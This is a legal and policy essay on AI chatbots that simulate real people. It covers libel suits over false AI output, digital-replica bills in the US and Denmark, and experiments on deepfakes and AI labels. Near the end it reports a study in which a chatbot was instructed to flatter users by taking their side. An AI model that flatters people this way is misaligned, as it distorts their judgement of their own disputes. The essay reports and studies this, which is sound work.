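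In October 2025 he sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products. They included claims that he had committed rape, had a criminal record and had abused an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true.

Starbuck's most unusual evidence comes from the output of Google's AI. He says its responses included claims that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. He relies on the number to show publication and on the supposed bias to show actual malice. Google replied that he could not call the AI's statements about him fabrications while relying on its statements about Google as true.

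Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. At this stage, Delaware courts assume that the claimant's allegations are true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Adams therefore would not rule out that the AI could keep count of its users and understand its own design. She acknowledged that the theory was sensational but postponed examining it until both sides had exchanged evidence. She also postponed considering Google's disclaimers, because she had no record of which warnings users had seen. Google had assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so she did not decide that question.

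The theory about the AI's confession will probably fail. A language model answers questions about its own design as it answers any other, by producing plausible text, and a user who keeps asking whether it is biased can often get it to agree. Unless Google's records confirm the figure of 2,843,917, it is no more credible than the imaginary ex-wife. A persona's confession would be even weaker evidence, since it is instructed to stay in character.

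Starbuck's complaints to Google are better evidence. He publicly alerted the company in December 2023, and its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. Every statement in the suit came after those letters. If the letters identified the same falsehoods, and the people responsible read them and did nothing, Google may have known about its products' false output. Adams had not seen the letters, so this remains to be proved. Still, anyone who finds a libellous persona of themselves would do well to complain in writing and keep a copy.

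Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, seems to have the strongest case. Its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, had told people that the state attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit, and the company says none of the sources Google cited mentioned one. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained the claim was false. The company puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

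The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this claim as much stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and can point to lost business. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota state courts without ruling on the libel claim itself, because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving the case to federal court.

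### Who published the words

In all these cases, the company that ran the chatbot also supplied the model, so the claimant had an obvious defendant. With a persona, one person may write the character, another may ask the question, and a company's model writes the answer.

American platforms usually avoid liability for what their users post because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The immunity depends on who provided the information. As Browning explains, the law counts anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing information as its provider, so more than one party can be responsible for the same sentence.

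If a user of a public platform creates a chatbot of a senator and writes its greeting as "Welcome! I take bribes," Section 230 should protect the platform, because the user wrote that line. But if the greeting is harmless and the platform's model later makes up a story about a bribe, it is hard to see how anyone but the platform provided the information. According to the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content at all. Google did not rely on Section 230 in the motion that Adams rejected.

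The difficult cases lie between these two. A user might instruct the chatbot to admit to bribery whenever anyone mentions money, and the model might do so in its own words. Some American courts have asked whether a website materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Under that test, the platform could argue that the user made the accusation and the model only rephrased it. That argument would weaken with each detail the model added, such as an amount or the name of a hotel.

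Section 230 does not protect users from liability for their own words. Someone who gets the persona to confess and posts the confession as genuine has published a statement they know to be false, which is a very clear case of actual malice. But a fan who wrote one innocent line of instructions neither wrote nor expected the story about the bribe, and at first probably nobody at the platform knew about it either. A senator might then be the subject of a false and damaging statement but have no defendant with the necessary fault. Her position improves once she has complained, because anyone who then keeps the chatbot running unchanged knows what it says.

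### England and Germany

English law has no actual malice rule, and it presumes that a defamatory statement is false. The defendant must prove that the statement was substantially true, which a company can't do if its chatbot invented the story. But section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 helps defendants by requiring that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation.

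Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks that someone in Walters's position would struggle to show serious harm in England, because the only reader did not believe the story. A chatbot also gives different users different answers, so a claimant may not be able to prove how many people saw the damaging answer. English courts have not yet decided who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement. But Tedone expects disclaimers to become less effective as people trust AI more, which would help later claimants.

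English law also has a defence of honest opinion. It applies to a statement that readers would recognise as opinion, if the statement indicates its basis and an honest person could have held that opinion on the facts. A columnist who calls a minister a coward might use this defence, but it fits poorly when a chatbot playing the minister says "I am a coward", because the chatbot's maker is not openly giving an opinion of the minister. If users think the minister really said it, the false statement is that he did. The maker may not need the defence if users know he did not.

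German claimants can get an injunction against a false statement without proving malice. xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users from its own account on the social network X. In August 2025 Grok listed organisations that supposedly depended on government money and wrote that Campact, a campaigning group, got a large share of its funds from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

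On 23 September 2025, Hamburg's regional court banned xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025). The judges did not accept that readers would discount the statement because an AI had written it. Grok described its answers as based on facts, so readers would probably trust it more. The judges also held that xAI had made the words its own by presenting them on its account. xAI had a chance to show that the claim was true but offered no evidence. The order was preliminary, and the court made it without an oral hearing.

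A Munich court reached a similar result on 28 May 2026, after a hearing. Google's AI Overviews had wrongly linked two publishers to scams, and ASIS International (2026) reports that Google left the errors in place after the publishers formally demanded that it stop. According to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026), Google argued that users generally know AI answers may be wrong, but the court still issued a preliminary injunction. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* notes that Google said it would appeal.

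These rulings would readily apply to a chatbot of a politician that promises answers based on her record. They apply less clearly to one whose every reply is obviously a joke, because the Hamburg court relied on readers taking Grok's words as fact. German law also doesn't fully support the view that only falsehood should be punished. The Hamburg order rests on the group's right of personality, and under the principle in Eppler's case that right can cover invented words even if they would not lower anyone's opinion of the claimant.

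### What defamation law leaves out

Defamation law is little use against false statements that flatter. A 1958 children's biography of the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn made up dialogue and gave him a war medal he had never won. He won his case under the New York statute on commercial use of a person's name instead. A chatbot that makes a novelist kinder and braver than she is would cause the same problem. She would also have no claim over a trivial error, such as the chatbot saying that she prefers tea when she can't stand it.

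Sexual simulations are a more serious gap in this view. In 1995 Britain's highest court rejected a libel claim by two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours*. A newspaper had printed images from a computer game that showed the actors' faces on the bodies of people in pornographic poses. The article said that the actors had not taken part, and the judges held that ordinary readers would read the article and understand this. By the same logic, an honest label protects the developer of a sexual chatbot, even though it does not help the person the chatbot simulates.

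Private chats pose another problem for this view. A man who builds a chatbot of his colleague and talks to it alone has told no one else anything about her. If a company's model supplied the words, the company has arguably published them to him, but he knows they are invented, so her reputation is unchanged. Even when many strangers use a chatbot, the person it imitates normally can't see what it told them. Starbuck had to rely on the AI's own count partly because Google holds the records.

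Supporters of the view could reply that the law is right to ignore these cases because nobody has come to believe anything bad about anyone. That reply is reasonable for the novelist and her tea, but much less convincing for the actors in *Neighbours*, who never objected that readers might have been fooled. Anyone who thinks the actors were wronged has to accept that some simulations are wrong even though they are not false.

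### Applying the view to the test cases

Under this view, the comedian in Case A should not be punished as long as his chatbot sticks to absurd boasts. A head of government who wanted to sue would need to find a reply that a reasonable user might take as fact. "I sold my shares the day before the announcement" could qualify if it came up in an otherwise serious conversation, despite the label.

The company in Case B may sell its writing coach if it makes clear that the author has not written or approved the advice. Without that notice, the author could claim false endorsement. She might also have a defamation claim if the advice made her look incompetent or dishonest. For example, Grammarly suggested an invented patient in Julia Angwin's name, and a reader who thought she had recommended it would think much less of her.

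Under this view, Case C, the flirtatious companion with the actress's voice, goes unpunished because the app's users know that she is not speaking and so learn nothing false about her. She might sue if a recording circulated without its label and people took it as real, but her claim would cover only the recording. This gap is the strongest reason to reject the view as a complete account of what is wrong with simulating people.

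In Case D, the voter-information chatbot, the view and the law behind it lead to different results. "I will fight to reopen it" attributes a promise to a candidate who has made none, and some voters may choose her because of it. Under the view, this is clearly a wrong if voters take the promise as hers, but she would probably lose a defamation suit because a promise to save jobs rarely damages anybody's reputation. She would have a better chance if the chatbot had said, "Let it close, those workers were lazy." Even then, as a public figure in the United States, she would have to prove that the civic group acted with actual malice. A written complaint after the first such answer would make malice easier to prove, but the election might be over before a court heard the case.

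## Laws on digital replicas and the gap they leave for text

Since 2024, legislators have been writing laws specifically for AI copies of people. These laws borrow from all four views. They start from the person's consent, let people license their identities for money, make exceptions for satire and news, and apply only to realistic copies, which are the most likely to fool somebody. Most use the term "digital replica", meaning a realistic computer-generated copy of a person's voice or appearance. A text-only chatbot reproduces neither, so it can simulate a living person without making a digital replica.

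### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The most detailed proposal is the *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill championed by Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Marsha Blackburn. It is the fourth version in roughly three years, according to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, an overview by the law firm Manatt.

The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as a particular individual's voice or visual likeness. It must be a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission containing a performance the person did not give. A real performance also counts if somebody has materially altered its fundamental character.

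The bill would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorise replicas of themselves. It classifies this as a property right, but people could not sell it outright while alive, only license it. An adult's licence could last up to ten years, and the adult would have to personally sign a document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A child's licence could last up to five years, would end when the child turned 18 and would need a court's approval. Union agreements that address replicas would be exempt from these limits.

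An actress who licensed her persona at 22 would therefore be free of the contract by 32. The company could still use replicas it had already made, under the licence's terms. This rule is easy to apply to a finished film. The bill doesn't address chatbots directly, but the company probably couldn't keep running a talking chatbot after the licence expired, because it produces new speech in every conversation.

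A company would be liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public, or for offering a product designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specific people or marketed for that purpose. The maker of a general voice-cloning tool would not be liable even if some customers misused it. The defendant must have known that the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. Platforms that host users' material normally become liable only after a formal complaint or a court order.

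The exceptions cover news, public affairs and sports reporting in which the replica is relevant to the story. They also cover documentaries and biographical works, even partly fictionalised ones, unless the replica creates the false impression that the person took part. Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody are exempt if they are "bona fide" and the use is "consistent with the public interest". None of these exceptions applies to replicas that depict sexually explicit conduct.

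Labelling a replica as unauthorised or AI-made is no defence, and a developer who does so is as liable as one who hides these facts. Liability is therefore not limited to deception. A label could still help indirectly, for instance as evidence that a documentary did not present the replica as real footage.

A successful claimant would receive her actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the replica, or a fixed sum if that is larger. The fixed sum is $5,000 per work if the defendant is an individual and $25,000 per work for most companies. A platform that had made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Like California's $750 minimum, the fixed sums mainly help people who are not famous.

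The bill would override state claims about digital replicas in expressive works, except for claims under laws that existed on 2 January 2025 and under state laws on sexual or election-related replicas. States could still regulate text-only personas, because the bill overrides only claims about digital replicas.

### Takedowns and the dispute over satire

The bill relies heavily on notice and takedown, in which a platform avoids liability by removing material after a complaint. Platforms could not use Section 230, their usual immunity for what users post, because the bill counts as intellectual property law, which Section 230 does not cover.

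The person imitated, or her representative, sends the platform a signed complaint, which must identify the material and state a good-faith belief that no exception applies. The platform must then remove the material as soon as it feasibly can. Sites built around user uploads must also use digital fingerprints to find and remove matching copies that appear later. Fingerprint matching works for a video that people keep reposting, but it would do little against a talking chatbot, which says something different each time.

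Whoever posted the material can respond with a counter-notice, but responding is harder than complaining. The complainant can sign electronically, while the poster must sign by hand in front of a notary, explain under penalty of perjury which exception applies, and accept the authority of a US federal court. The platform sends the complainant a copy of the counter-notice, including the poster's address. It may restore the material after waiting at least 14 days, unless the complainant has sued.

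These rules would be hard on the comedian in Case A if he gave his parody of a head of government a cloned voice. His chatbot probably falls within the satire exception, but to claim it he would have to give his home address to the politician's lawyers, and the jokes might be out of date by the time the chatbot was back online. Under the bill, a complainant who knowingly makes a false claim that a replica is unauthorised, or who complains without considering the exceptions in good faith, owes at least $25,000, but the comedian would have to sue to collect it.

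The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Republican senator Mike Lee nevertheless warned that the draft might "inadvertently chill free speech", and three colleagues, including Ted Cruz, also noted concerns, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). NetChoice, a technology industry group, argued that the penalties would push platforms to remove lawful material and called the counter-notice system unworkable. But TikTok and YouTube support the bill, as does the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which gathered more than 16,000 signatures for it.

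On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but fails if one senator objects. Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relying on Politico, reports that he questioned whether the bill might apply to satire from sites like *The Onion*, or to the AI-generated pictures and videos that President Trump often shares. Blackburn replied that the bill would not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz objected again on 17 November. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next.

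Cruz's worry about *The Onion* looks exaggerated, because the bill explicitly exempts satire and the site's written articles contain no replica. His concern is more persuasive for a realistic video that some viewers take as a joke and others as news, because a court would have to decide whether it was "bona fide" satire. Most disputes would never reach court, since a platform loses very little by removing a lawful parody but loses its protection from liability if it keeps an unlawful replica. The exception would protect satire better if the person responding to a takedown could sign electronically and keep their address private until somebody sued.

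### Denmark's section 73a

Denmark's government wants to add a section, 73a, to its Copyright Act. It would forbid publicly sharing realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's physical characteristics, such as their appearance and voice, without that person's consent. Like the American bill, it would protect everyone, not only performers.

Satire and parody would not need consent, unless they amount to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests. Suppose a satirist publishes a realistic video of the prime minister announcing that the banks will close on Friday. If viewers were likely to believe it and rush to withdraw their savings, the exemption for satire would not cover it. The American bill has no equivalent rule about misinformation, although a court might reach the same result by finding that the satire was not "bona fide".

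The Danish rule usefully states which danger makes satire unlawful. But somebody has to judge what counts as misinformation, and that could be a politician's lawyer writing to a cautious platform. A clear label should help the satirist, because viewers who know a video is a joke are not misinformed.

After a first bill failed to pass, Danish culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced a new one on 8 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), published that day. Somebody had turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). She hoped the law could take effect on 1 January 2027, but the bill still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent*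 (2026). It was not yet in force in early December, although Olson (2026) already wrote of a "new deepfake regime" in *Denmark's unique deepfake law*.

Olson, a lawyer at Zacco, which sponsored the article, presents the Danish rule as a way to get content taken down under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires platforms to handle complaints about illegal content but mostly leaves national law to define what is illegal. A Danish actress could therefore use the existing complaints procedure against an imitation of her without first proving that it was defamatory or sexual.

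### Whether a right that people can license protects them

Trade publications disagree about what kind of law Denmark is making. Olson calls it "copyright-based", while the headline of World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* classes it with personality rights, which protect dignity. The classification matters because owners can ordinarily sell their copyrights, whereas many civil-law countries restrict trade in personality rights. Article 992 of China's Civil Code, for example, forbids people to give up or transfer theirs. They can license their image, but Article 1022 lets them end even a fixed-term licence early for a good reason.

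The American law professor Jennifer Rothman has argued for years that a transferable right of publicity can leave people with less control over their identities. Once the right is property, a record company can demand it in a standard contract, and creditors or a divorcing spouse may try to claim it.

The committee's version of the NO FAKES Act addresses the part of this objection that concerns creditors and careless agents. It adds that the right cannot pass to someone else during the person's life through bankruptcy, a court order or similar legal process. It also removes wording in the original bill that would have let a representative sign a licence on an adult's behalf.

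The bill's limits on licences don't address unequal bargaining power. To get a recording contract, a 19-year-old singer may have to grant exclusive rights to her digital voice for the full ten years. The bill requires a specific description of the uses, but a company can meet that requirement with a long list. The bill also doesn't let her withdraw early if she comes to hate what the replica says. People who see identity as a commercial asset will find this acceptable because she was paid, but on the consent view it is a serious defect, which a right to end the licence early, like China's, would largely fix.

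### State laws in force

Tennessee passed the first well-known American law of this kind in March 2024. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act extended an older statute on names and photographs to voices, including simulated ones. It also made people liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness without authorisation and for distributing tools whose main purpose is to produce it. As Roll Call notes, the act lets music labels enforce the rights of artists under contract to them, and the federal bill contains a similar provision.

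New York's and California's main replica laws give living people only limited protection. Since January 2025, both states have restricted contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them. Both states also restrict replicas of dead performers. A living person who never signed anything must usually rely on older law, such as sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law.

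| Law | Position in early December 2026 | What it protects | Text-only chatbot using a real name | The same chatbot with a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (US) | Blocked in the Senate | Voice and visual likeness | Not covered | Covered if offered to the public, with exceptions |
| Section 73a (Denmark) | Not in force; proposed start 1 January 2027 | Physical characteristics, such as appearance and voice | Not covered | Covered if offered to the public, with a satire exception |
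| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | In force | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | Covered mainly when the name helps to advertise or sell something | Covered, with exceptions for protected speech |
| New York replica laws | In force | Performers' contracts; dead performers | Not covered; older law may apply | Covered if the person signed a replica contract; otherwise older law |
| California replica laws | In force | Performers' contracts; dead personalities | Not covered; older law may apply | Covered if the person signed a replica contract; otherwise older law |

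### Testing the definitions on a chatbot that only writes

The writing coach in Case B criticises subscribers' drafts in a living author's name and manner. Its comments meet the first part of the federal definition because they are newly created and computer-generated. They might also be "highly realistic" if the author's regular readers could not tell them from her own.

The claim fails at the next step, which requires the representation to be identifiable as her voice or visual likeness. The bill pairs "voice" with "visual likeness" and refers throughout to recordings and performances, so a court would almost certainly read the word as the sound of a person speaking, even if her lawyer argued that authors have a "voice" on the page.

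The definition includes replicas in a "transmission", but that word only describes the form a replica can take. A chat message sent over the internet must still reproduce her voice or appearance to qualify. A screenshot of the chat doesn't qualify either, because it is an image but doesn't show her.

A profile picture gives the author little extra protection. If the company uses a real photograph of her, it isn't a replica because it isn't newly computer-generated. If the company uses a realistic AI portrait, she can have it removed as a replica, but the company can replace it with a drawing of a fountain pen and keep the chatbot running. The rule against products designed to make replicas doesn't help her either, because it depends on the same definition.

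The Danish text leads to the same result more directly. The coach's comments are digitally generated and may imitate her realistically, but they don't imitate a physical characteristic, because a person's opinions, vocabulary and habit of cutting adverbs are not physical.

Tennessee's statute at least protects names, so a company that uses the author's name to sell subscriptions there may be liable, much as it would be in New York. The ELVIS Act's provisions for AI, on publishing imitations and distributing tools, cover her voice and likeness but not her name. They would not apply to a free, text-based chatbot that mocks a politician or answers voters' questions.

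The New York and California contract rules have the same gap. If the author had signed a vague clause letting her publisher build "interactive products" from her work, these rules could protect her against a cloned voice but not against a chatbot that writes as her.

The older doctrines therefore govern text-only personas. The author can use the right of publicity and, in Europe, also her personality rights and data-protection law. In the United States, these doctrines give the candidate in Case D very little protection, and no replica law adds any.

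Lawmakers have good reasons to leave writing out. A right over prose style would threaten spoof diaries and novels that use real people as narrators. Replicas of voices and faces are also more persuasive than imitated prose, because many people still trust a recording, while few treat a paragraph as proof that someone said something.

But the main argument for these laws also applies to text. Coons defended his bill by saying that replicas make it look as if we "said things we never said and did things we never did". A chatbot that writes "I will fight to reopen it" in a candidate's name makes it look as if the candidate said something they never said, even without audio. A legislature could cover text chatbots without giving anyone ownership of a style. It could require consent only when a company sells first-person conversations under a living person's name, and keep the exceptions for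 satire, fiction and news. That rule would cover the writing coach and exempt the parody. It would miss the free voter-information chatbot, which may be better left to election law.

### Adding a cloned voice

The result is very different if the chatbot speaks aloud in the person's voice. In Case C, the flirtatious companion modelled on an actress, the app's maker cloned her voice from an interview. The clone is computer-generated and her friends recognise it, so it meets the federal definition if it is realistic enough. The app is probably also a product designed mainly to produce replicas of a specific person, because the maker built it to speak as her. The maker could not defend itself by showing that users knew they were talking to a machine, and the companion is not satire, news or biography. The Danish bill would also require her consent.

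If the federal bill became law, the actress would have an easier case because she would not have to show that the app used her voice for commercial advantage, that customers thought she had endorsed it, or that anyone believed a false statement about her. A hobbyist who gave the companion away would also be liable, which would close the largest gap in the commercial view.

But the maker could respond by switching the voice off. Neither the federal bill nor the Danish one would then apply, even if the companion kept the actress's name, her biography and the same flirtatious messages. Removing the voice would satisfy her if she objects mainly to strangers using it, but if she objects to being made into their girlfriend, she would have to rely on the older doctrines. The Beijing Internet Court's reasoning about the bookkeeping app would help her more, because the court considered the simulated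 relationship as well as the photographs and the name.

Adding a cloned voice also changes Case D. The civic group could argue that its chatbot is a public-affairs account of the candidate's record. That argument is plausible when the voice reads out a vote she cast in 2023, but much weaker when it promises to save the factory. The group would have no comparable argument under Denmark's satire exception, because its chatbot isn't satire.

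Neither bill covers private use, even of a cloned voice, because both restrict making a replica available to the public. The man who builds a chatbot from his colleague's messages could clone her voice from a voicemail and listen to it every evening, and neither bill would apply as long as he shared it with nobody else. If he sent the chatbot's link to the whole office, she might have a claim, but a court would first have to decide whether one office counts as the public.

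## Whether people believe simulations, and whether labels help

A clear label mostly answers the objection that simulating a person is false, but not the objection that the person didn't consent. The proposed NO FAKES Act doesn't accept a label as a defence.

Experiments can test the falsehood view's assumption that people will disregard what they know is fake, though they can't show whether consent matters morally. The results so far suggest that the assumption is only partly true. Most people notice a label and believe it, but many still rely on the fake's content, and they may think worse of the person shown even when they believe none of it.

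### Simulated answers that seemed more authentic than real ones

Herbold and colleagues' study of *Question Time* panellists shows how convincing a simulation can be without a label. They took 520 real answers from episodes broadcast in 2020 and 2021, and had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions while posing as the same people. Half the panellists were politicians, and most of the others were business people, journalists, medical experts or writers. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers on five-point scales for authenticity (how likely the speaker was to have really said this), coherence and relevance to the question.

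People who saw one answer at a time rated the simulated answers higher than the real ones for authenticity, coherence and relevance. The average authenticity ratings were about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart (d = 0.66), and the differences for coherence (d = 1.25) and relevance (d = 1.23) were nearly twice as large. When people compared a real and a simulated answer side by side, they still found the simulated one more authentic, but only slightly (d = 0.22).

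The readers rated real answers as less authentic when the researchers attributed them to randomly chosen panellists (d = 0.46). But an answer only had to sound plausible for the speaker. Simulated answers that differed from what the panellist had really said seemed about as authentic as those that matched it. Voters could therefore find the promise about the factory in Case D, the voter-information chatbot, convincing even if the candidate would never make it.

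The comparison favoured the model in one respect, because readers judged transcripts of the panellists' unscripted speech on live television against the model's tidy written paragraphs. The panellists said "I think" and similar phrases far more often than the model did, but this apparently didn't help readers recognise them.

The study also doesn't show how long a simulation would stay convincing in conversation, because each person judged separate answers of about 200 words and could not ask a follow-up question. Later work with newer models has tested this only on a small scale. In 20 live chats run by Wellyanto and colleagues, for example, acquaintances of the imitated researcher did little better than chance. Herbold and colleagues did not mention AI until the end, so they could not measure the effect of a label. More than 85 percent of their participants wanted any use of AI in public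 debate to be made explicit.

### What an AI label tells people

A notice that says only "this is AI" often tells chatbot users something they already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 1,500 people discussed a policy issue with a chatbot. One group saw an AI label first, and 97.8 percent of them remembered it afterwards. But 98 percent of the people who saw no label still knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and nearly 30 percent of them misremembered seeing a label.

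A third group saw a notice about the chatbot's persuasive intent, which did make it less persuasive. Fewer people remembered this notice (79 percent), but it contained something they could not have guessed from the screen. Users of a real-person persona probably know that a machine is typing, but they may not know whether the famous person agreed to take part or which answers come from the public record. A label such as "Not approved by her, and some answers are invented" could therefore be much more informative than "AI-generated".

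People can also believe a label and be persuaded anyway. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. One group read that an expert AI model had written the message, another read that a human policy expert had, and a third read nothing about the author. Around 92 percent of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive they were.

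That result is less worrying than it seems, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument for paying athletes is just as sound if a machine wrote it. A persona's words are different because their force depends on who seems to be speaking. The promise "I will fight to reopen it" matters to a voter only if the candidate made it, so a voter who understands the label has a good reason to ignore it.

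### Believing a fake after a warning

Many people do not ignore such sentences, at least on video. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched John Carter, a fictional local official, apparently caught on hidden camera admitting he had taken a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

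Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In the second experiment, the average was 2.14 for people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 for those who saw it with the specific warning, and −0.29 for the control group. The warning removed about three-fifths of the video's effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who were warned said they thought the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still concluded from what Carter said in it that he was guilty.

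The third experiment used a different story, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The deepfake was made from one three-minute recording of an actor. Without a warning, 87.5 percent of viewers believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56 percent with a warning.

A fake can also damage somebody who doesn't appear in it. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed British participants a deepfake witness who accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those from people who saw no video. Combining the warning with a voiceover saying the witness had fraud convictions only roughly halved the effect. A labelled chatbot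 of a senator might similarly harm a colleague by accusing him of something.

These experiments probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Participants knew almost nothing about Carter beyond what they learned from the fake video, and both he and his story were fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that some participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot. People who chat with a simulated prime minister have years of other information to draw on. They are also often reading text, which is weaker evidence than a film of somebody confessing.

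The best evidence for labels comes from images that had already circulated online. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, some of them of politicians and celebrities. Every label reduced belief in the post's claims, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A label that said the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief somewhat more, by 0.34. But a label that mentioned only AI had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post. This matters for the person shown because people who see a shared copy may not see the label.

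Labels also have a downside. When Clark and Lewandowsky put their specific warning on a genuine video, viewers became more likely to think it was fake. A politician who really did say something embarrassing would benefit from that confusion. In the same study, a general reminder that deepfakes exist didn't help people identify the fake, but it made them less sure of Carter's guilt whether the video was real or not. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings.

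### When nobody is fooled but opinions still fall

Defamation law mostly assumes that a fake harms a person's reputation only if people believe it. Petrova (2026), *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a test of this assumption by Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and his colleagues. More than 3,000 American and Dutch adults took part over a week in 2021. Some of the Americans saw a doctored video in which Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the people who stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch version, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, verbally attacked immigrants.

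Viewers found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought less of Pelosi and Buma after watching the fakes. Opinions fell most among people who had liked the politician beforehand. Fact-checks made viewers even more sceptical of the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations, and general advice on spotting false news had almost no effect. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), however, reports that journalists' fact-checks can reduce the harm.

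Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. The videos were also extreme and slightly flawed, with speech by voice actors, so a subtler fake might be more believable and do more lasting harm. Clark and Lewandowsky found a similar effect on judgements of character. People who had been warned about the Carter video rated him much less suitable for public office than the control group did.

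If this effect is real, it weakens the claim that a label cures most of the wrong. The falsehood view gives no obvious reason to object to a labelled video that makes people dislike Pelosi for a speech they know she never gave. But the effect doesn't prove the consent view, since a good cartoon can also make people dislike a politician, and few people think cartoonists should need permission.

All these videos made their subjects look bad. A persona can also make somebody look better, as the *Question Time* results suggest. The simulated panellists stayed on the subject and made more sense than the real ones. A candidate might gain votes from a chatbot that is more articulate than she is, and her opponent could fairly object, but these experiments did not measure that effect.

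### Whether users of companion chatbots keep the label in mind

A companion chatbot, such as the one with the actress's voice in Case C, may talk to the same user every night for months. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes users as having a "dual consciousness", meaning that they know the chatbot can't care about them but feel attached to it anyway. One user of the companion app Replika acknowledged that the companion was an AI but wrote, "she does genuinely make me happy". *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026), a research review, concludes that telling users once that they are talking to AI may not prevent attachment.

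Knowing that a chatbot is AI affects how people behave. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports an experiment in which people shared more personal information when they believed the chatbot was a person. But this knowledge may not weaken the chatbot's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw stronger warnings about flattery or the harm it does. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them. Joshua Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, points in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) to growing evidence that AI labels can even deepen users' trust.

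Reminding users more often that a chatbot isn't human might hurt some of them. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher, argues in University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge them. Reminding a lonely person of that fact could cause distress without telling them anything new. She and her co-author present an argument rather than an experiment, and they call for more research.

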